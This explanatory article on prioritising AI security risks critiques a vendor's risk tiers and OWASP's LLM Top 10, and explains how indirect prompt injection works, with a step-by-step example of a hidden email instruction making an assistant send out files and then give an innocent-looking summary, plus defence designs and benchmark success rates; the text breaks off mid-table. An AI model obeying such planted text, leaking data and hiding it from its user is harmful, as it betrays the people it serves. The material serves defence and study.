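# Ranking AI security risks: which need controls now and which need governance

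## What does it mean to sort AI security risks into tiers?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and the data and tools they can reach, against attack, misuse and mistakes. Organisations that adopt these systems take on more risks than their staff can treat at once, so they commonly sort the risks into tiers by urgency to decide which to treat first. PurpleSec's *AI Security Risks & Threats*, a reference page the security vendor last updated on 9 April 2026, sorts them in a typical way, with three risks that need immediate controls, three that need governance structures, and two on a watch list. Judging such a ranking takes some knowledge of how the systems work and what security specialists mean by "risk".

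### An assistant that reads company email

Many of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM produces text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far, then adding that token and predicting again. It works from the text in its context window, which *Context windows*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, defines as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself.

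An LLM alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are ordinary programs that search a mailbox, open a file or send a message. In the usual pattern, described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), the application receives a request in everyday language, the LLM turns it into a plan of action, and the application carries out the plan by calling tools. Agents also have permissions and often a memory. Reed Smith mentions both in its summary of the joint guidance on agents that the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

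Suppose a company gives each employee an assistant that can search the employee's email, calendar and shared documents, and can write and send messages. An employee types "What is the current status of Project A?" The application puts the developer's standing instructions in the context window, followed by the question. The LLM requests a search of the mailbox for "Project A". Ordinary software runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the context window, and the LLM summarizes them. If the employee had instead asked it to answer a customer's query, the assistant would have read the customer's email, looked for the facts in other messages and sent a reply.

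By the end of that exchange, the context window holds text from the developer, the employee and everyone who wrote one of the emails, some of them strangers. The model cannot reliably tell these sources apart. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that current LLMs enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The model can therefore treat a sentence in a stranger's email as a command.

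Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse an assistant much like this one. They point out that the employee using it has nothing to gain by tricking it, because it has the same access as the employee. An outsider could benefit greatly, and can attack just by sending an email or a calendar invitation. The outsider might want the assistant to leak confidential plans, write to a colleague in the employee's name asking for approval of a sensitive action, or delete a message the employee ought to see. An attack can also alter an action the employee did request, for example by hiding stolen information in a legitimate reply as invisible characters.

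### Threat, vulnerability, incident and risk

Much of the field still uses definitions from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), published by NIST, the US standards institute. The guide defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system. The stranger's email is a threat, but a threat doesn't have to be malicious. NIST also counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat, so an employee pasting a confidential plan into a public chatbot to improve the wording is a threat too.

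A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. The email assistant has at least two. Its LLM cannot separate instructions from data, and its permissions let it write to any address. The second is excessive agency, the usual name for functions, permissions or autonomy beyond what a system's task needs.

An incident is an event that has already happened, such as the loss of the Project A files. People confuse incidents with vulnerabilities surprisingly often. In 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant of this type, send private data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's national cyber security centre (NCSC-IE), describes this attack, EchoLeak, in a group of cases that it calls "incidents". The group includes both flaws that somebody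 exploited and flaws that were only discovered. Measuring how often attackers succeed requires counting the two separately.

NIST defines risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens an organisation, typically a function of the harm the event would do and how likely it is to occur. A very harmful event that almost never happens can therefore carry less risk than a moderately harmful one that happens every month.

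Severity, urgency and priority also differ. Severity is how bad the consequences of a flaw could be. The best-known measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, which maintains the system, states in a heading that the base score measures severity, not risk. NIST uses "severity" more loosely, for the relative importance of fixing a flaw, which it says depends on context. Urgency is how much worse things get if nobody acts this week. Priority is a task's place in the queue after somebody has weighed severity, likelihood and urgency against the cost of the fix.

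A severe problem can have a low priority. For example, the same company might keep a second assistant on a stand-alone computer in its archive, where two archivists use it to search old company records. A tester discovers that a certain string of text gives its author complete control of the machine. This flaw is very severe, but no outsider can get text into the computer or data out of it. The computer also has no network connection, which NIST gives as an example of a condition that lowers the likelihood of attack. The email assistant has a milder flaw that lets it attach certain internal files to outgoing mail without asking, but any stranger can try to exploit it today. To use invented figures, if the archive flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a €2 million loss, the expected loss is €2,000 a year. If the email flaw has a 1 in 5 chance each year of causing a €100,000 loss,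 the expected loss is €20,000 a year. The company should repair the email assistant first, especially if the repair takes only an afternoon.

### PurpleSec's three tiers and four steps

PurpleSec lists 21 AI security risks and advises companies to begin by sorting them into three tiers.

Risks in the top tier need immediate controls, which are safeguards a company can apply to a system now. These risks are prompt injection (text that makes an LLM application behave in a way its developer did not intend), data exfiltration (unauthorised movement of information out of an organisation's systems) and insider misuse. PurpleSec's glossary defines insider misuse as deliberate abuse by trusted users, though its longer article on the same risks includes negligence. For the email assistant, an immediate control would be removing its permission to send messages to addresses outside the company.

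The middle tier contains regulatory non-compliance (breaking laws such as the EU's data protection regulation or its AI Act), algorithmic bias (systematic errors that treat some groups unfairly) and lack of auditability (the inability to trace or reproduce what a system did). PurpleSec says these risks require governance structures "before incidents force reactive fixes". Governance here means that someone has the authority to decide, rules to decide by and records of what happened. For example, an engineer can block the email assistant's access to the personnel department's mail in minutes, but someone needs the authority to decide whether to block it.

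The watch list contains watermark evasion, which means removing the hidden marks that identify content as machine-made, and inconsistent outputs between models, which occur when two models in one workflow interpret the same input differently.

That makes eight risks with a tier. The other thirteen, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety limits) and poisoned training data, have none.

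PurpleSec pairs the tiers with four steps: inventory, map, score, and act. The company with the email assistant would apply them roughly as follows.

1. *Inventory.* It catalogues every AI system in use. The search turns up the official assistant and also some shadow AI, tools that staff use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Several salespeople, say, have been summarising contracts in personal chatbot accounts.
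2. *Map.* It matches each system to the listed risks according to how the system works and what data it can reach. The assistant reads outside mail, which exposes it to prompt injection, and it can send confidential documents, which exposes it to data exfiltration. The personal accounts raise insider misuse and, if the contracts name individuals, data protection law.
3. *Score.* It rates each risk by likelihood and business impact, using whatever assessment method it already has.
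4. *Act.* The scored list becomes the security team's backlog, the queue of jobs it works through.

PurpleSec recommends repeating the review at least every quarter, and immediately after a change such as a new AI vendor or regulation.

The tiers and the steps can conflict, because the tiers give every company the same order while the steps produce a different order for each. PurpleSec accepts that the risks vary with use. It says companies that run off-the-shelf tools mainly face insider misuse, hidden instructions in documents and AI-assisted social engineering, whereas those with customer-facing AI face prompt injection, jailbreaks and regulatory non-compliance. One of the main risks for the customer-facing group is therefore in the middle tier. PurpleSec gives no rule for cases where a company's own scores contradict the tiers. The sensible reading is that the tiers are a starting guess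 and the scores should override them.

### How well the placements are supported

PurpleSec's only evidence for its tiers is that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first among LLM vulnerabilities two years running. That ranking is relevant to only one of the eight placements, and PurpleSec offers no incident counts, loss figures or experiments to support the other seven. Its companion article, *The Top AI Security Risks (Updated 2026)*, gives real cases for most of the risks, in the middle tier as well as the top one, including a €15 million fine for OpenAI in Italy. Such cases show that a risk is real, but they cannot show which risk to treat first.

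The article also rates all 21 risks, but the ratings do not fit the tiers well. Detectability is scored in the opposite direction from the other columns, since a low value appears to mean that the harm is hard to notice.

| Tier | Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Detectability | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate controls | Prompt injection | High | High | Medium | Critical |
| Immediate controls | Data exfiltration | Critical | High | Medium | Medium in the summary table, Critical in the text |
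| Immediate controls | Insider misuse | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Governance structures | Regulatory non-compliance | Critical | Medium | Medium | High |
| Governance structures | Algorithmic bias | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Governance structures | Lack of auditability | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Watch list | Watermark evasion | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Watch list | Inconsistent outputs between models | Medium | Medium | High | Low in the summary table, Medium in the text |

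Insider misuse and algorithmic bias have the same entry in every column but are in different tiers. Regulatory non-compliance has the same overall rating as insider misuse and a higher impact rating. Watermark evasion is rated High and is on the watch list. Five risks that PurpleSec rates Critical have no tier: jailbreaks, supply chain compromise, poisoned training data, extraction of private training data from a model, and deepfakes.

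The overall ratings also don't follow from the columns. In the summary table, prompt injection, human error and brand damage all have high impact, high likelihood and medium detectability, yet they are rated Critical, High and Medium respectively. PurpleSec must be using some further judgement that it does not explain. It could reply that the tiers sort risks by the kind of treatment they need, while the ratings sort them by size. That is a fair defence of the mismatch between tiers and ratings, but it means the tiers no longer tell a company what is most urgent.

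PurpleSec also stands to earn money from both the top and middle tiers. Its article advertises PromptShield, a filter for AI prompts, as protection against "the most critical AI security risks", and the company offers AI security assessments and help with governance and policy. This commercial interest does not make the ranking wrong, and vendors often know their field well, but it is a reason to look for support elsewhere. That applies particularly to prompt injection, where David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" the attack. Some residual risk, the risk left after controls are in place, will remain whatever they buy.

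### Three claims to test

Stripped of its presentation, the scheme rests on three claims.

*Prompt injection deserves first place.* This is the only placement with outside support, and the email assistant example makes it plausible, since anyone who can send an email can attempt the attack. But an expert ranking is a judgement about danger, and it needs to be checked against what attackers have done and how often they succeed.

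*Data exfiltration and insider misuse are as urgent as prompt injection.* One difficulty is that prompt injection is a method of attack, data exfiltration is a harm that may result from it, and an insider is a source of threat. When a stranger's email makes the assistant send out the Project A files, the same event is both prompt injection and data exfiltration, and a control on outgoing mail addresses both. PurpleSec itself describes attacks that start with injection, lead to exfiltration and then breach the AI Act, so they span the top and middle tiers.

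People who run such systems may also rank the risks differently. When NCSC-IE surveyed Irish public bodies, seven of the twelve respondents were very concerned about shadow AI, and at most one was very concerned about prompt injection or jailbreaking. The sample was very small, with twelve responses from 77 invitations, and the survey measured concern rather than harm, but the results don't support ranking prompt injection first.

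Handling governance-dependent risks on a separate track makes sense if they differ in kind from other risks. Otherwise, the middle tier is just a list of risks to address later, and some of them may not be able to wait. NIST makes no such distinction and counts governance failures, such as inconsistent decisions about priorities, as vulnerabilities alongside software flaws. NCSC-IE goes further and makes AI governance and usage policies an immediate priority, including for tools that staff already use informally.

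PurpleSec's own remedies also cross between technical controls and governance. Its list for insider misuse includes training staff in the company's acceptable-use policy, which is governance, and its list for lack of auditability begins with comprehensive logging, which is a technical control. The company in the example could switch on logging for its email assistant as quickly as it could remove a permission, though someone would still have to decide who reads the logs.

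## How does prompt injection work, and how far can it be prevented?

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, for example a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will later read, such as an email, a web page or a CV, without using the application themselves. The email assistant is mainly exposed to indirect injection.

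### From a stranger's email to an outgoing message

An indirect attack on the assistant could go like this:

1. The attacker writes an email that looks like ordinary marketing. One passage addresses an AI system instead of a person and describes an action, such as finding the Project A files and sending them to an outside address. The attacker can hide the passage from human readers by giving it the same colour as the background.
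2. The email arrives in the employee's inbox. It carries no malicious program, so a virus scanner has nothing to find, and the employee doesn't have to open it.
3. Later the employee asks the assistant which messages are urgent. Ordinary software fetches the recent emails, including the attacker's, and copies their text into the context window.
4. The LLM predicts what should follow all this text. Normally that is a summary. If the attack works, it is a request to search for "Project A", and then a request to send a message.
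5. The application checks whether the assistant has permission to search and to send. It has both, so the application carries out the requests. Nothing in them shows which text in the context window led to them.
6. The LLM writes a normal-looking summary of the inbox, and the employee gets on with the day.

The innocent-looking summary at the end matters because it is often all the user sees. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in attacking agents, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, very close to the example here, a user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker's fake marketing message had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A log of tool calls would reveal the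 trick, but such logs are too long for users to realistically check.

The attack fails if the software never fetches the email, if the LLM ignores the planted passage, if the application blocks mail to strangers, or if the employee has to approve the message and notices something odd. Most research has gone into getting the LLM to ignore the passage.

### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

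Developers try to make an LLM treat emails purely as material to read. Applications put special markers around the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched text, and developers train models to give each kind of text a different weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the LLM computes the next token from the whole sequence, using the same calculation for every token in it. Nothing in that calculation blocks the words of an email from affecting which tool call comes next. Training can make this effect rare but cannot rule it out, because training only changes probabilities.

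Users also want emails to affect what the assistant does. If a message says a meeting has moved to three o'clock, the assistant should give the new time. If the employee asks it to deal with a client's request, it should act on what the client wrote. A legitimate request and an attack can use nearly the same words. They differ in who wrote them and whether the employee agreed to them, and the text alone is poor evidence of either.

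### The comparison with SQL injection

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this makes prompt injection a harder problem than SQL injection, the older attack that most security staff compare it to. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose customers find their orders on a shop's website by typing their name into a box, and the carelessly programmed site pastes whatever they type into a command, roughly "find the orders of ___". A visitor who types the right punctuation after a name can end that command early and start another, such as one that lists everybody's orders. The database receives a single string of text and runs all of it.

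Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website first sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure. The website then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the slot, and the database can only compare that text with the names on file. If the visitor types a command, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. This works against every possible input, including new kinds of attack, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

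An LLM has no such slot, since everything it reads goes into the same sequence. David C therefore prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. For example, a backup program may be able to read every file on a server. A junior employee, who may open only one folder, asks it to copy the payroll file into that folder. If the program checks only its own permissions, it makes the copy. Programmers can fix this by making the program check the employee's permissions instead. That fix isn't available for the email assistant, because the application cannot determine whether a request to send a message came from the employee's words or a stranger's. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" for this reason, and concludes that organisations can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but should not expect to eliminate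 it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, an LLM may be the wrong tool for it.

The description of the mechanism is right for current LLMs, and it shows that the model offers no guarantee against prompt injection, but it doesn't show that attacks will succeed often. Few companies would worry about a weakness that only one hostile email in a billion could exploit, so how much the argument matters in practice depends on measured success rates. The argument also concerns only the model, and the ordinary software around it in a company's system can enforce strict rules even if the model can't.

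SQL injection has a complete fix, yet attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after the technique was discovered, because so many websites had not protected themselves. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from LLM applications whose developers did not consider prompt injection.

### Filters, training and marking

A detection filter scans text for signs of an attack before the LLM acts on it. The crudest filters block known phrases, and David C is wary of them because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Better filters are themselves AI models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that these make attacks harder, since an attacker must deceive the filter as well as the assistant, but note that they still rely on heuristics and are not guaranteed to catch every attack.

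Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results that the company published with the model in September, reports attacks on coding tasks with and without a filter. The filter, which inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it, reduced an automated attacker's success rate from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. But it rarely stopped an attacker that could keep trying. With 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of them, compared with 38 without the filter.

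Training a model to put its legitimate instructions first works well against direct injection but less well against indirect injection. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded hundreds of times as often as direct ones, though the two tests may not have been equally hard. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For a company choosing a model for an email assistant, the relevant figure is the one for indirect attacks.

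Marking untrusted text means labelling it, for instance by wrapping each email in tags that identify it as outside content. David C notes that Microsoft found several ways of marking data that make injection harder, and that even simple tags can help. Marking takes almost no effort, so it is generally worth doing. But the LLM processes the labels as more text, so they don't guarantee protection any more than training does.

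*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past many that had looked very strong against fixed sets of attacks.

### Success rates in the tests of 2026

Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to more than 90%. These rates come from tests that differ in the model, the attacker, the number of attempts allowed and the agent's task.

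In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. These rates count every attempt, but participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, after seeing the agent's response. The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions.

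Attackers in the contest also saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real stranger would have to guess much of this. The researchers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. "Upper bound" may be slightly too strong, since most scenarios disqualified attacks that worked but left visible traces.

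*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection published in October, reports a higher average success rate across its models, which include older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of attacked runs as scored by an LLM judge, and in 15.4% under a rule-based check of the outcomes. The attacks also interfered with ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks when not attacked and 62.6% under attack, according to the LLM judge.

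Gray Swan, the security company behind the contest, has turned successful entries into a standard test. Anthropic reports results for a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. At 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic left out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

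In December 2026 Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on new models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers using up to 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron and Kimi have open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. A company that runs such a model on its own machines to keep its data private may make the email assistant much easier to hijack, unless it adds its own protections. Gray Swan updates its attacks regularly, so the December figures are not directly comparable with those from September.

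Fixed attacks can flatter a model, as Anthropic itself warns. It therefore also used automated attackers that had practised on the test scenarios, and a set of browser attacks written against an older model. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 vary enormously with the setting:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Both figures with added safeguards |
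|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The coding figures for Fable 5.1 include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes it any request that a safety filter flags as being about hacking. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test with the newer attacker. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have diverted the most potent attacks and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune. The same attacker did succeed directly against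 Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. In any case, customers get the whole system, including the older model.

A perfect score can also go out of date quickly. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. By September, the newer attacker was succeeding in 90.93% of its attempts on coding tasks against Claude Opus 5. The environments may have differed, but it is more likely that the attacker had improved than that the newer model had become so much worse.

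The tool-use part of Gray Swan's test is the closest match to the email assistant. Attacks on Fable 5.1 in that part had a success rate of 0.0%, even with 15 attempts. This does not show that the risk is zero, because the test used fixed attacks and Anthropic's card has no results for an adaptive attacker in this setting.

### From one attempt to many

Sending an email costs next to nothing, so an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is:

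1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through in ten attempts, about 10% in a hundred and 63% in a thousand. At 1% per attempt, the chance is 63% after a hundred attempts. At 8.5%, the highest rate in the contest, it is 59% after ten.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though, and the formula can be badly wrong. Anthropic's results make it possible to check, because they give both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

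| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Breached scenarios if attempts were independent | Breached scenarios in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, earlier attacker, with filter | 2.05% | 200 | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5, operating a computer, no filter | 2.50% | 200 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browsing, no safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

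The formula predicts far too many breaches because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks never work in 20 scenarios and work 4% of the time in another 20, the average success rate is 2%, but only about 20 scenarios will have been breached even after 200 attempts per scenario. Persistence helps an attacker greatly if a system is somewhat vulnerable but not if it is truly resistant, and an average rate doesn't show which kind a company has. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer also rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, which would give 79% after eight independent attempts, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

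Attempts also aren't independent if the attacker learns from each failure, which improves the chance of success on the next attempt. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant, practise on a private account and send the target only the version that worked, so the first email a company receives may follow hundreds of drafts. Attackers who practise on the real target are more likely to be discovered. David C advises companies to log the assistant's tool calls and investigate failed ones, which can be early signs that someone is refining an attack.

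Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant had an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised, the attacker could expect about one victim. But a thousand copies of the same assistant reading the same email will tend to behave alike. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that all thousand send out their owners' files, and otherwise nothing happens. The average loss is the same, but a company can absorb one leaked mailbox far more easily than a thousand at once.

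### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

No company can count on an LLM to ignore every attack, so the remaining option is to limit what a successful attack can do. David C passes on a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can send an employee a message but can do nothing else inside the company, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email should only be able to show text to the employee.

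This rule would prevent the theft of the Project A files, because the assistant would lose the ability to search and send as soon as it read the attacker's message. It would also stop the assistant from answering a customer's query with facts from other emails, one of the jobs the company bought it for. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes an admission that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

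Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that give up less. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

In the *action selector* design, the LLM matches the employee's request to an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. It could open the latest message from a named colleague but couldn't summarise that message. A hostile email has no influence because the LLM never reads it.

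In the plan-then-execute pattern, the LLM chooses all its tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If an employee asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A prompt injection in the calendar can't add a recipient or another step, but it can still change what the email says.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate LLM without tools reads each document and gives a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the document is an invoice. Another step combines the answers. A hostile document can cause a wrong answer about itself but cannot affect how the system treats the others.

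In the dual LLM design, one LLM has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the second LLM finds a phone number in an email, for example, ordinary software stores the number under a label. The first LLM can then tell the software to insert the labelled item into a message without seeing the number.

In the *code-then-execute* design, the LLM writes a short program for the task, and ordinary software runs it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses this design.

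In *context minimisation*, the application deletes text from the context window once it has served its purpose. This mostly helps against direct injection. The car dealer's chatbot would turn the customer's message into a database search and delete the message before writing its reply, so any plea for a discount would no longer be in the context when the chatbot quotes a price.

CaMeL's design goes furthest towards keeping the assistant useful. If the employee asks about the status of Project A, the LLM might write this program before it has seen a single email:

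```
emails  = search_mailbox("Project A")
summary = llm_without_tools("Summarise the current status", emails)
show_to_employee(summary)
```

A stranger's email may end up in `emails` and distort `summary`, but it cannot add a line that sends a message, because the program was complete before the software fetched the email. The program also shows which data flows into which action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that this could improve another common safeguard, asking the user to approve sensitive actions. People who must approve everything get tired and start approving unsafe actions too. With an explicit program, the software could ask only when outside text is about to go into a risky action, such as a payment.

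Writing the program in advance makes the agent less flexible. Such a program can't handle "read the client's latest email and do whatever she asks", because the right steps depend on an email the LLM has not yet read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building narrower agents.

These designs also don't stop an attacker from planting false information in the content. A planted sentence could make the assistant report that Project A is cancelled, and an employee who believes it may do damage even if the assistant sends nothing. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they prevent a visitor from giving the database commands but not from entering a false address. The problem is worse with an LLM, because the false information reaches the employee as a fluent summary from the company's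 own software.

The NCSC's conclusion therefore holds for the model and for general-purpose assistants, where a company can only make attacks rarer and less harmful. It is too pessimistic about particular actions in a narrower system. If the surrounding software blocks mail to addresses outside the company, no planted sentence can make the assistant send it, barring an ordinary bug in that software. David C recommends this kind of safeguard and cites both CaMeL and the design patterns, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The company in the example could block outside mail immediately, but the assistant could then no longer reply to customers. A plan-then-execute version could restore replies to addresses the employee has named, but the employee would have to check the text before it goes out.

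## Why is prompt injection ranked first when few incidents are recorded?

Laboratory tests show how often prompt injection works when somebody tries it, but not how many people try it on real companies or how much harm results. PurpleSec instead bases prompt injection's first place on the Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP's list of the most serious risks in software built on LLMs. Specialists decided the order of that list by vote until August 2026, when OWASP also compared their opinions with thousands of incident records. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used the records alone. OWASP still ranked it first, arguing that few incidents are recorded because defenders work so hard to stop the attacks.

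### Three editions, three first places

OWASP was already known for its Top 10 list of web application risks. CrowdStrike describes the LLM list as a parallel to it with different categories, because web applications have problems such as faulty access control, while the LLM list covers areas such as training data and the tools a model can call. According to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, OWASP began the project because no systematic security framework for AI existed.

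Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time of the first edition, labelled 2023–24, so the contributors relied mostly on their own judgement. They ranked prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure, the exposure of confidential data through an LLM application, sixth. Wilson recalls that prompt injection then seemed comparable to SQL injection, a flaw that careful programmers could largely avoid.

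The second edition is called the 2025 list, although its cover is dated 18 November 2024. Strategize Your Career's *AI Security* reports more than 600 contributors from at least 18 countries. This edition added entries for misinformation, leaked system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and weaknesses in the databases that applications search for relevant documents. Prompt injection stayed first, and sensitive information disclosure rose to second.

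OWASP (2026) published the third edition in early August. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The top two risks in the ranking did not change.

Prompt injection has therefore led all three editions, but the three results are not fully independent. Hundreds of practitioners from the same professional community voted each time, and later voters knew the earlier results. The votes are closer to one opinion held for three years than to three separate findings, so PurpleSec's point that prompt injection came first "two years running" adds little to the evidence from the first vote.

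### How OWASP combined votes and incidents in 2026

OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read each record and sort it by type of risk. The classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 records, or 86%, and the other 1,075 were not counted.

The vote counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incidents for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who defended this split by saying that the list is a product of consensus and that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgment of the people who do the work. According to ReversingLabs, they also told readers that, with a quarter of the weight, the incidents can move an entry by a tier if opinion and evidence are far apart, but can't change the list as a whole.

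This produced the following order:

| 2026 | Risk | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text that makes an application behave in ways its developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of personal, confidential or secret data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Tampered or unreliable models, data and components from outside | 3 |
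| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training or reference data that changes a model's behaviour | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up huge costs, disrupt the service or copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False or misleading output that people or programs act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and tool descriptions that users should not see | 7 |
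| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in databases that find documents by similarity of meaning | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Software that uses a model's output without checking it | 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any entry. Help Net Security attributes this to voters' growing worry about cost. An agent can turn one request into dozens or hundreds of operations, so an attacker can run up a large bill with little effort. Improper output handling fell furthest, by five places, even though OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because those above it had become more urgent, and that output handling is no safer than before. Four other entries fell one place each.

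Like the Irish NCSC's list of cases, the 6,639 records mix discovered flaws with actual harms, since vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products. The total is therefore not a count of attacks on companies.

### What the weighting does to first place

If the score were a weighted average of ranks, the risk with the most votes could miss first place even with votes making up 75% of the score. OWASP reports that the vote and the incidents fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it was second in both, its average rank is 2. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its average is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which would have cost it first place. On that reading, OWASP's method must have allowed for something more than rank, such as the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote.

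The next table illustrates this with invented scores (not OWASP's) out of 100 for four of the risks. The last three columns show the combined score when the vote carries 75%, 50% and 25% of the weight.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Vote 75% | Vote 50% | Vote 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 5 | **76.3** | 52.5 | 28.8 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 80 | 72.5 | **75.0** | **77.5** |
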